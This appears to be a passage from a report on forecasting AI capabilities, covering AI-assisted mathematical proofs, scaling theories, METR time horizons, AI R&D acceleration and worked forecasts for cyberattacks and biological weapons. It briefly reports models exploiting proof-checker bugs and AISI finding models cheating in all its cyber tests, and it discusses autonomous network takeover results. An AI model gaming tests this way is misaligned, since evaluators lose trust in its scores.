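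In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a method that disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that any method for solving a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT must, in the worst case, take time that grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle. Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had found the core of its method with no human input. Solving example puzzles could not have established the result, because it covers puzzles of every size, but a computer could check the proof. Most experts had believed that no such method existed, so the models can't have reproduced it from their training data. But the idea can't have been very hard to follow, since researchers published simpler proofs within days.

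### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is a conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a staff member asked an unreleased Claude model in the summer to try to prove it. The model failed, but it drew on earlier research to improve a related result, raising the proven minimum share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6 to 67.2 percent.

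On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a complete proof he had found with Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces much of Alpöge's statement, which calls the proof a descendant of an argument by Stepanov. Stepanov had handled a related but easier problem by counting how many times over a function is zero at a point. This count has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge combined two ideas, one of them new, from a simplified version of the problem and identified a setting where they might work again. Claude then suggested imitating Stepanov's count with a long chain of theta lifts, an existing tool for turning functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. For a sum over the first million numbers, the chain would have about a thousand links.

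The proof thus seems to combine mostly known methods in a new way, with a few new ideas. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* divides the proof into 14 components and places the difficulty in a single estimate, which uses theta lifts and other established tools of number theory. The steps from that estimate to the hypothesis are well understood. In March, Tao had said that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. The latter seems closer to what happened, though Williams thinks it is too early to know whether the proof contains ideas of wider use.

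This proof is strong evidence that a model can go far beyond what it has learned by recombining it, though forecasters sometimes assume otherwise.

It is harder to say how much of the result came from Claude's own reasoning. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with several hundred results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. The failed attempt in the summer is not a fair comparison, because the model may have changed since then. Alpöge's timeline also starts with an argument that OpenAI announced on October 6, so he and Claude had material that didn't exist in the summer. To separate Claude's reasoning from Alpöge's guidance, someone would have to give the same model the same material without his help.

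### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed that it was correct. They had checked four things:

- The formal statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, really is the Riemann hypothesis.
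- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people found independently.
- The code proves exactly that statement and not a similar one.
- Several separately written checking programs accept the proof.

The last check matters more than it used to. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how AI models became good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026, which raised the worry that a model might exploit a bug instead of proving anything. Breitner hasn't seen a model do this unless someone asked it to. He wrote one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, and that checker has a formal proof of its own correctness.

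Mathematicians could accept the result this quickly only because nobody had to understand it first. On the day Alpöge's proof came out, another mathematician announced a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI. Readers reported problems in it within hours, and mathematicians were still working through it days later. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) lists that day's AI-assisted results in order of how well people had digested them, starting with a proof about fluid flow that exists both in Lean and in a human-readable version, and ending with the Riemann proof.

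In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov in 1997 by searching far more positions than any person could. His automatic analysis found steps from 12 fields of mathematics in the proof, and 29 percent of the links between steps joined different fields. Both figures were the highest among the five proofs he compared. The figures are rough, because Zador, who is not a mathematician, sorted the steps by the names of files and results. The Riemann proof's length also gave it more room to touch many fields.

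AlphaZero is probably a better comparison than Deep Blue. The number of possible arguments grows so fast with length that no computer could try even a tiny fraction of those as long as this proof. Claude must therefore have proposed steps that were much better than random, and Lean could then reject the ones that failed. Better proposals can partly make up for less checking, and more checking for worse proposals, but this proof needed a great deal of both.

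People disagree about what these results mean for other fields. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about advanced AI, expects the methods to work for anything that people can definitely test, including improvements to AI itself. Williams thinks the skill may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so that a model could solve the hardest problems there and still struggle to plan a wedding. Both could be right, because no program can check a wedding plan the way Lean checks a proof. Many tasks fall in between, with checks that are slow, expensive or sometimes wrong. To estimate how much reasoning will add to one of these tasks, a forecaster should find out what check the model's users will have, and let the model use it during the test as often as those users could.

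## Predicting whether a capability will grow smoothly or jump

Coverage and gains from reasoning describe what a model can do today. To predict what later models will do, a forecaster also needs to know whether a capability is likely to follow its past trend. Some capabilities improve a little with every model, while others stay near zero for years and then rise within one or two releases.

### Why a growing store gives a smooth curve

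Larger networks improve predictably on average, yet particular abilities often appear suddenly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain both facts by assuming that a network learns separate skills, such as recalling a fact or carrying out a small algorithm, and either has each skill or lacks it. Some skills are useful far more often than others, and the network learns the most useful ones first.

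Suppose the share of cases that need the k-th most common skill is proportional to

1 / k^(α + 1)

where α is a positive number that sets how quickly the rarer skills become rare. A network that has learned the first n skills fails only on cases that need a rarer one. Adding up those cases gives a share roughly proportional to

1 / n^α

If α is 1, the second skill is a quarter as common as the first, the third a ninth as common, and so on.

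| Skills learned | Cases still failed | Cases that need the last skill learned |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 0.60% | 0.006% |
| 1,000 | 0.061% | 0.00006% |

Learning the hundredth skill lowers the overall failure rate from 0.611 to 0.605 percent, a change too small to notice. But for someone whose case needs that skill, the network goes from always failing to always succeeding. The logarithmic curve that Gobet and Simon found for chess memory is close to the limiting case where α is 0 and every tenfold increase in patterns adds the same number of points.

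The quantization model can also roughly predict when a rare skill will appear. Suppose a network needs 100 examples of a skill to learn it. With α at 1, it learns the tenth skill after about 16,000 training examples and the hundredth after about 1.6 million, so learning ten times as many skills takes 100 times as much data. A forecaster can make this prediction by estimating how often a skill occurs in the training data and how many examples the model needed for similar skills. Only distinct examples count, because repeating the same text adds no new rare skills, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out.

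Michaud and colleagues tested the idea by training a neural network on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, some far more common than others. Each subtask was to determine whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones contained an odd or even number of ones. The network's performance on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then improved abruptly, usually sooner for the common ones. But its average loss, a measure of how badly it predicts, fell smoothly.

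Language models fit the theory less well. In a family of seven models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, the average loss of the six smallest fell by about 17 percent for every tenfold increase in size, but the largest model did not fit the curve. Loss on a few tokens dropped suddenly at one size, but loss on most tokens fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that several skills help to predict those tokens, which could be true but makes the theory harder to refute.

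The theory may also predict that rare skills will appear later than they actually do. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory predicts the effect of network size well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training. In the alternative "domino" model, a network learns skills one after another at a steady pace, so ten times as many skills take only ten times as many training steps.

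A forecaster should at least not rely on the average. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites a study by Kangaslahti and colleagues that broke down a language model's loss by group of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden. The engineer with the pump model could plot a separate curve for each type of fault.

### How chess programs improved

Computer chess has one of the longest records of gradual progress. Mac Hack, the first program to play in human tournaments, had a rating of about 1500 in the late 1960s. Belle reached master level, at about 2250, in 1983, and in 1997 Deep Blue beat Kasparov, whose rating was about 2800. Programs gained about 40 to 50 points a year for three decades. *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) estimates that the climb from beginner to world champion took about four decades, and that doubling a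 program's hardware added 30 to 60 points. If hardware doubled every two years, it contributed 15 to 30 points a year, and better programs and specially designed chips contributed the rest.

These programs relied mostly on look-ahead search, yet they improved smoothly because faster hardware let them search a little deeper each year. A steady trend therefore doesn't prove that a skill depends on stored patterns.

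A steady trend can also break. When Grace wrote in January 2015, Go programs had also been improving gradually and were still worse than the best people. AlphaGo beat the European champion that October and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, five months later. Grace had noted that general AI might progress faster than chess programs had if the progress came from better algorithms instead of better hardware.

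### How scoring can create a jump

Some apparent jumps come from the way researchers score a test. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) lists abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, on one set of arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply from that size on.

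Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that apparent jumps in capability were often caused by the scoring. Suppose an answer has five digits, and a model's chance of getting each digit right rises steadily with the model's size. A score that counts only completely correct answers rises much more abruptly.

| Each digit right | Whole answer right |
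|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 77% |

When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic, the sudden rise became smooth. They also found that more than 92 percent of the apparent jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

Later work showed that scoring can't fully explain sudden jumps. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues found that on some tests models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even when the scoring method could register gradual improvement. Scoring also doesn't fully explain the jump in the networks that suddenly learned modular addition, because the way they handled unseen pairs of numbers had changed.

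A jump created by the scoring method may still be real to the model's users. For example, a bank transfer fails completely if one digit of the account number is wrong. When only a fully correct answer is useful, a forecaster should predict the all-or-nothing score and watch the partial-credit score for signs that the all-or-nothing score is about to rise.

### A task with 50 steps

Long tasks produce jumps in much the same way, because a single failed step can ruin the result. The following model is an illustration, with invented numbers. A task has 50 steps, and the AI model recognises 95 percent of steps and does them correctly. It fails the rest, and each step's outcome is independent of the others. Its chance of completing the task is

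0.95⁵⁰ = 7.7%

Now suppose step-by-step reasoning solves 80 percent of the unrecognised steps. The model gets 95 percent of steps right by recognition and another 4 percent by reasoning, or 99 percent in total. The chance of completing the task becomes

0.99⁵⁰ = 60.5%

The model has stored no new patterns. To get the same improvement from stored patterns alone, it would have to cut the share of unrecognised steps from 5 to 1 percent. In the quantization model with α = 1, this would take five times as many patterns and 25 times as much data.

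Reasoning need not produce a jump if it improves gradually.

| Unrecognised steps solved by reasoning | Each step right | Whole task completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 7.7% |
| 20% | 96% | 13.0% |
| 40% | 97% | 21.8% |
| 60% | 98% | 36.4% |
| 80% | 99% | 60.5% |

If models improve by one row of this table each year, the success rate rises quickly, but a forecaster can predict the increase. If a single new training method takes a model from the first row to the last, the same increase looks like a jump.

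### Shared causes of failure and recovery from errors

Steps usually don't fail independently. A model that doesn't know a certain make of pump will have trouble with many steps of a task involving that pump, but with few steps of other tasks. The next table keeps the average share of correct steps at 95 percent without reasoning and 99 percent with it, but changes how the failures cluster.

| Where the failures fall | Tasks completed without reasoning | With reasoning |
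|---|---|---|
| Evenly across all tasks | 7.7% | 60.5% |
| Mostly in half of the tasks (91% of steps right there, 99% in the other half) | 31% | 65% |
| All in the same 5% of tasks | 95% | 99% |

In the last row, reasoning lets the model complete four fifths of the bad tasks, but the overall success rate can hardly jump because the model already completes nearly everything. A forecaster who knows only the average success rate per step therefore can't calculate the success rate for whole tasks, and has to measure it.

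A shared cause can also make the jump larger. Suppose the model does 49 of the 50 steps perfectly but always fails at the same one, such as reading a certain file format. It gets 98 percent of steps right but completes no tasks. When it learns that one step, it completes all of them. This kind of jump is the hardest to see in a total score, but it is easy to find by looking at where the attempts stop.

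Models can also detect a mistake and try again. In the original example, a model that doesn't use reasoning but corrects half of its failed steps gets 97.5 percent of steps right and completes 28 percent of tasks. With reasoning, correcting half of the remaining errors raises the success rate from 60.5 to 78 percent. Retrying doesn't help with steps that can't be undone, such as sending the wrong email to a customer. The model also has to detect the mistake, which is hardest on an unfamiliar step.

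### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress on long tasks with the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half the time. A task's length is the time a human expert takes to complete it. The 80 percent horizon is shorter because models are more reliable on shorter tasks.

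The example with independent steps shows why a horizon can grow steadily. A model that gets 95 percent of steps right has an even chance of finishing a task of about 13.5 steps, and one that gets 99 percent right has an even chance at 69 steps. The second model fails a fifth as often per step, so its horizon is about five times as long. If the failure rate halves at regular intervals, the horizon roughly doubles at the same intervals. This fits *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original study, which attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

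That study estimated the 50 percent horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. METR published its newest results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the seven-month rate.

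The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that error would shift the date when a model reaches a given horizon by just over four months. The newest horizons depend mostly on estimated human times, because few people have done such long tasks under observation.

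### What a time horizon hides

A time horizon averages over familiar and unfamiliar tasks of the same length, so it can hide a large difference between them. The time a person needs for a step is a poor measure of how unfamiliar that step is to a model. An engineer may need only a minute for a step she has seen hundreds of times, even if nothing like it appears in the model's training data.

OpenAI's agents performed unevenly across tasks in the company's internal results. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex programming tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

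*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's horizons with data from inside two companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the tasks models could handle at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. Faisal puts the internal horizons at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google.

An 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes is surprisingly short for agents that complete nearly half of tasks lasting two to four hours. If every minute of work carried the same risk of failure, the 50 percent horizon would be about three times as long as the 80 percent one. At OpenAI it seems to be roughly ten times as long. The two figures come from different analyses, but one would expect a ratio this high if failures cluster in certain kinds of task, so that agents can do some long tasks but fail at some short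 ones.

Part of the gap may come from tasks that nobody could complete as stated. If 15 percent of requests are impossible, a model has to succeed at 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. If the risk of failure per minute is constant, that alone would shorten the 80 percent horizon to about a quarter of its length. If 20 percent were impossible, the horizon would be zero for any model. Naam's ratios are therefore good evidence that test results overstate reliability in daily work, but weaker evidence that models lack the ability to do it.

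Models also do worse on tasks without a clear right answer. METR asked models to design tests that its researchers could use, and the researchers found none of the results useful. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, came close to the standard, while a year earlier every model had fallen clearly below it. METR has too few tasks of this kind to say yet how fast models are improving at them, so forecasters should not apply the 3.6-month doubling time to such work.

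### Training and tools that unlock existing knowledge

A model may already have most of the knowledge a task needs but be unable to use it. New training or tools can then raise its performance quickly. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They had about the same loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, where a model learns to predict text. But they scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability, and reinforcement learning accounted for much of the difference.

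The same thing seems to have happened over several years. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from later stages of training and from letting models reason before they answer, so a forecaster who watched only pretraining would have missed it.

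Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* separates progress due to pretraining from other progress in models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with equal pretraining loss, newer ones still scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests. Their scores rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open models overall, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 percent. So about half of the progress would have continued even if pretraining had stopped improving, though this may not hold for the leading commercial models.

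The gains from new training are often uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained models for those conditions. Before predicting a jump in one field from a jump in another, a forecaster should therefore ask whether the new training covers similar tasks and whether users will have the same tools.

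### When the inputs grow faster

A capability can also depart from its trend because developers put more resources into it. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply yearly growth factors of 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending and 3 for the efficiency of algorithms to get about 11, which they round down to 10. If performance depends smoothly on the product of these three inputs, any change in the product's growth rate bends the curve of performance over time.

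If AI helpers doubled the speed of research on algorithms, efficiency would grow 9-fold in a year instead of 3-fold. Combined with growth in computing power, the total gain would be 34-fold instead of 11-fold. On the old trend, a 34-fold gain would take about 17 months. Overall progress would be only 45 percent faster because computing power would grow no faster than before.

In November 2026, two sets of data suggested that progress had sped up. The first came from OpenAI, which published the pretraining loss of 13 models on a sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the logarithmic measure of loss had fallen by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

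The break has at least two other possible explanations. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement error, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample is small. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI had problems with pretraining for two years and then solved them, so that delayed work produced its gains all at once. Comparing the old and new rates can't rule this out. Two years at the old rate would lower the measure by only 0.044, while half a year at the new rate lowers it by 0.078, but the delays would have slowed the old rate. The next few models will be more informative, because if gw is right, the fast decline should end once OpenAI has caught up.

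The break in loss doesn't clearly show up in broad measures of capability such as the ECI. On December 5, METR hypothesized that this gap may arise because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers loss a good way to predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that it doesn't capture reinforcement learning. A sudden fall in loss is therefore a reason to test new models sooner, but a poor basis for predicting any one skill.

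### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The second set of data came from Anthropic. METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concludes that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central figure as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

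The estimate depends heavily on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to help from AI, but calls this figure very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in computing power isn't the cause. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

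The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist gives a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of notes begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning models later. METR also thinks causes other than AI help probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

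One way to test this explanation is to check whether Anthropic's models made a single jump or are still improving at a faster pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the public models alone could fit a single jump with no later change in pace, but a faster pace fits better when he includes Anthropic's unreleased models. But nostalgebraist's explanation also predicts a faster pace, because OpenAI's progress stayed fast after 2024. So the unreleased models are good evidence that Anthropic sped up, but they only weakly indicate why.

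AI can also help with much of the work without removing whatever limits progress. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but it expected overall progress to lag behind these measures. The evidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up is fairly good overall, but the size and cause of the speedup are uncertain. A forecaster could reasonably allow for anything between the old pace and three times that pace, and should plot results against computing power as well as dates. If the curve bends only when plotted against dates, the inputs probably grew faster. If it also bends against computing power, better algorithms or a new method may be responsible.

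### Early signs of a jump

Forecasters can learn little from a near-zero score on whole tasks about how close a model is to succeeding. In the 50-step example with independent failures, raising the share of correct steps from 90 to 95 percent raises the task score from 0.5 to only 7.7 percent, but raising it to 99 percent brings the score to 60.5 percent. Forecasters should therefore score each step separately and record where each attempt stops. If most attempts stop at the same step, they can supply the right answer to that step and let the model continue. If the model then finishes most tasks, its score would jump once it learned to do that step itself.

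Occasional success is another warning, because reinforcement learning can build on it. Finding rare successes can take several hundred runs of each task, so it makes sense to look for them mainly in the capabilities that would matter most.

A forecaster can also look for knowledge that the model has but doesn't use, by comparing its normal score with its score when it gets a hint, a tool or much more time to reason. The larger the difference, the more the normal score could rise if a new training method taught the model to do without the help. Scores on unfamiliar cases can improve before the ordinary score does, as they did when Li and Webb's networks switched from shortcuts to a general rule.

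OpenAI released reasoning models first, and other developers followed. When one company's models jump in capability, a forecaster studying another company should also ask how long that second company would take to copy the method.

None of these signs is reliable alone. For example, two models with the same step scores can develop very differently if one makes random slips and the other lacks a skill that rarely appears in its training data.

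### Stating the forecast as a range

A forecast should treat smooth growth and a jump as separate possibilities. For example, a forecaster might think the AI model in the 50-step example will most likely improve a little over the next year, but also see several early signs of a jump.

| | Probability | Steps right | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth growth | 70% | 95–97% | 8–22% |
| Jump | 30% | 98–99.5% | 36–78% |

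With middle values of 13 percent for smooth growth and 60.5 percent for a jump, the average forecast is about 27 percent. That lies between the two ranges, so the forecaster considers it unlikely. Anyone who sees only the average will be badly prepared for either outcome. The 30 percent chance of a jump is a judgement, which the forecaster should base on how often similar capabilities have jumped and on early signs, and should revise after each new test.

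Even without a jump, the forecast range for a time horizon widens quickly. A time horizon of 40 hours, or one work week, grows to about 400 hours after a year if it doubles every 3.6 months. If the starting figure is 2.3 times too high and growth returns to the old seven-month doubling time, the horizon reaches only about 57 hours. If the starting figure is 2.3 times too low and the fast pace continues, the horizon reaches about 930 hours. These figures apply only to the kind of checkable tasks METR uses, and progress could also be slower or faster than either pace.

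Experienced forecasters have made their ranges too narrow. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits her January forecast of the longest 50 percent time horizon any model would have on METR's software tasks at the end of 2026. Her middle estimate was 24 hours, and she gave a 60 percent chance of a result between 15 and 40 hours. Within two months, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, more than twice the five hours of the best model at the time of her forecast. METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but Cotra already thought her forecast was much too low.

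For a dangerous capability, people usually need to know whether it will pass a certain level before the next test. The forecaster should state that level, the test conditions and the probability of passing it by a given date. The timing of the next test should depend on how fast the capability is growing. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it grows tenfold between yearly tests and about 80 percent between quarterly ones.

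## Two worked forecasts: cyberattacks and biological weapons

Someone attacking a computer network usually learns within seconds whether a step worked, while someone growing a virus may wait days. This difference affects almost every part of a forecast, including what a model can learn and how suddenly its skill may rise.

The forecaster first has to choose a precise question. For cyberattacks, a useful question is when a model that anyone can download will be able to take over a well-defended company network without human help. Biological weapons need two questions, because helping a beginner make a known weapon is different from helping an expert make a new one.

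### What there is to learn

Security experts know many types of flaw and can recognise the signs of one in a system they have never seen. They then test whether they can exploit it, so their work combines stored patterns with search. Public databases describe hundreds of thousands of known flaws, and the target's response quickly shows whether an attempt worked. The field therefore meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for learning from examples. Developers can also let a model practise on simulated networks as often as their budget allows.

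Biology meets the conditions less well. Published methods leave out much of what an experienced person sees or feels, such as whether cells look healthy. A failed experiment often doesn't show which step went wrong. Journals mostly print successes, so the records are missing most failures, a gap much like the one in college admissions files.

| | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| How experts work | Recognise a type of flaw, then test the guess | Follow written methods, but judge much by eye and hand |
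| Records | Flaw databases, program code, accounts of past attacks | Published methods, with few failures |
| Time until a result | Seconds to minutes | Days to weeks |
| Cost of a failed attempt | Usually small, unless a defender notices | Materials and often several days |
| Practice by the model alone | Simulated networks | Very limited without a real laboratory |

### Familiar flaws, faster attacks

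Recent cyberattacks mostly rely on familiar patterns. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI. The agency found these attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combined widely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC saw.

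This finding is only weak evidence about what AI models can't do, because an attacker has no reason to look for a new flaw while an old one still works, and cheap models are not the strongest ones. Testing whether a model can break into a network with no easy way in requires building such a network.

### How AISI measures cyber skill

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run the most detailed public tests. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 80 percent time horizons for cyber tasks, similar to the ones that METR measures for software. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest. It limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over the years.

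In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. If the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months, it would have reached eight hours around August 2027. But by May 2026, Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of more than eight hours every time, and GPT-5.5 did so on five. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model of its time, and six tasks are a small sample, but those limitations don't easily explain an error of more than a year. AISI couldn't tell whether the two models marked a single break or a new, faster trend.

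AISI also uses "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a small company network with no defenders. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, that difference could be chance. If the difference is real and the steps are independent, as in the 50-step example, Mythos Preview had about a 98.4 percent chance of completing each step and GPT-5.5 about 96.3 percent, so a gap of about two percentage points per step was enough to double the success rate.

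The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done so before, including the earlier version, so a forecaster who tests only new releases can miss a change within one model.

### A network with no planted way in

The designers of The Last Ones put weaknesses in it for models to find. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated research company with much stronger security and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took control of the simulated company without human help. Constantin (2026) gives the number of runs in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

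| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | None | All 11 that finished | All 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

A model with a true success rate below 78 percent would have less than a 5 percent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. The result for GPT-6 Astra is a little less certain, because it leaves out runs that didn't finish.

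Zero Energy is close to an out-of-distribution test. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. This behavior suggests that the models reasoned through the parts that no familiar flaw covered. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, 29 times the limit in AISI's test of shorter tasks, so a test with that limit would have missed the ability.

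The all-or-nothing score rose from zero with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100 percent with GPT-6 Astra. A single obstacle may have stopped every Sol run, or Sol may have failed at many. Scores for each stage would show which. The success rate on this range can't rise further, but time and cost can still fall. GPT-6.2 Astra took about a third as long as GPT-6 Astra.

Some features of the test made it easier than a real attack. Nobody responded to alarms, AISI had switched off one Windows protection that clashed with the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September onward. A mistake in the router settings also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Real networks contain mistakes like this too, but the test gives little evidence of how the models would have done without it. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, so members of the public could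 not simply repeat the result. However, a larger budget or an expert's guidance could have improved the models' performance.

Cheating is another reason to be cautious about such scores. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. A forecaster should therefore check how a model succeeded before counting the success, especially if the model used a shortcut that exists only in the test.

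### New weaknesses in cryptography

On November 30, six days after the NCSC's finding about familiar weaknesses, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found the results, which include a new attack. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack doesn't break the current US standards but will probably improve. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had found further weaknesses and restricted access to them, but didn't consider them an immediate threat to the public.

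The attack on lattices was new, so it can't have come from the model's training data. The result is consistent with the NCSC's assessment, which described what criminals had done with cheap tools. Anthropic's result came from an unreleased model working on a mathematical problem where a computer could check the proofs. This kind of cryptography research is also more like work on the Riemann hypothesis than like breaking into a company. The result is strong evidence that models can find new weaknesses, but weaker evidence about how soon attackers will use them.

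That delay depends partly on how quickly open models catch up. In mid-2026, AISI found that leading open models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. But AISI warned that these figures can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps. The NCSC has also assessed more than current crime, publishing *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* in December.

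### Virology questions

In biology, the best-known test of practical knowledge is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025. Its questions are about solving problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions from their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent on the test.

Models had thus passed the experts by spring 2025, so later scores add less to a forecast. Those in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) also cover only the 107 text-only questions, leaving out 172 that need images. Much of the skill that biologists don't write down is judging by eye, so a score on the text questions probably overstates how well a model could stand in for an experienced colleague.

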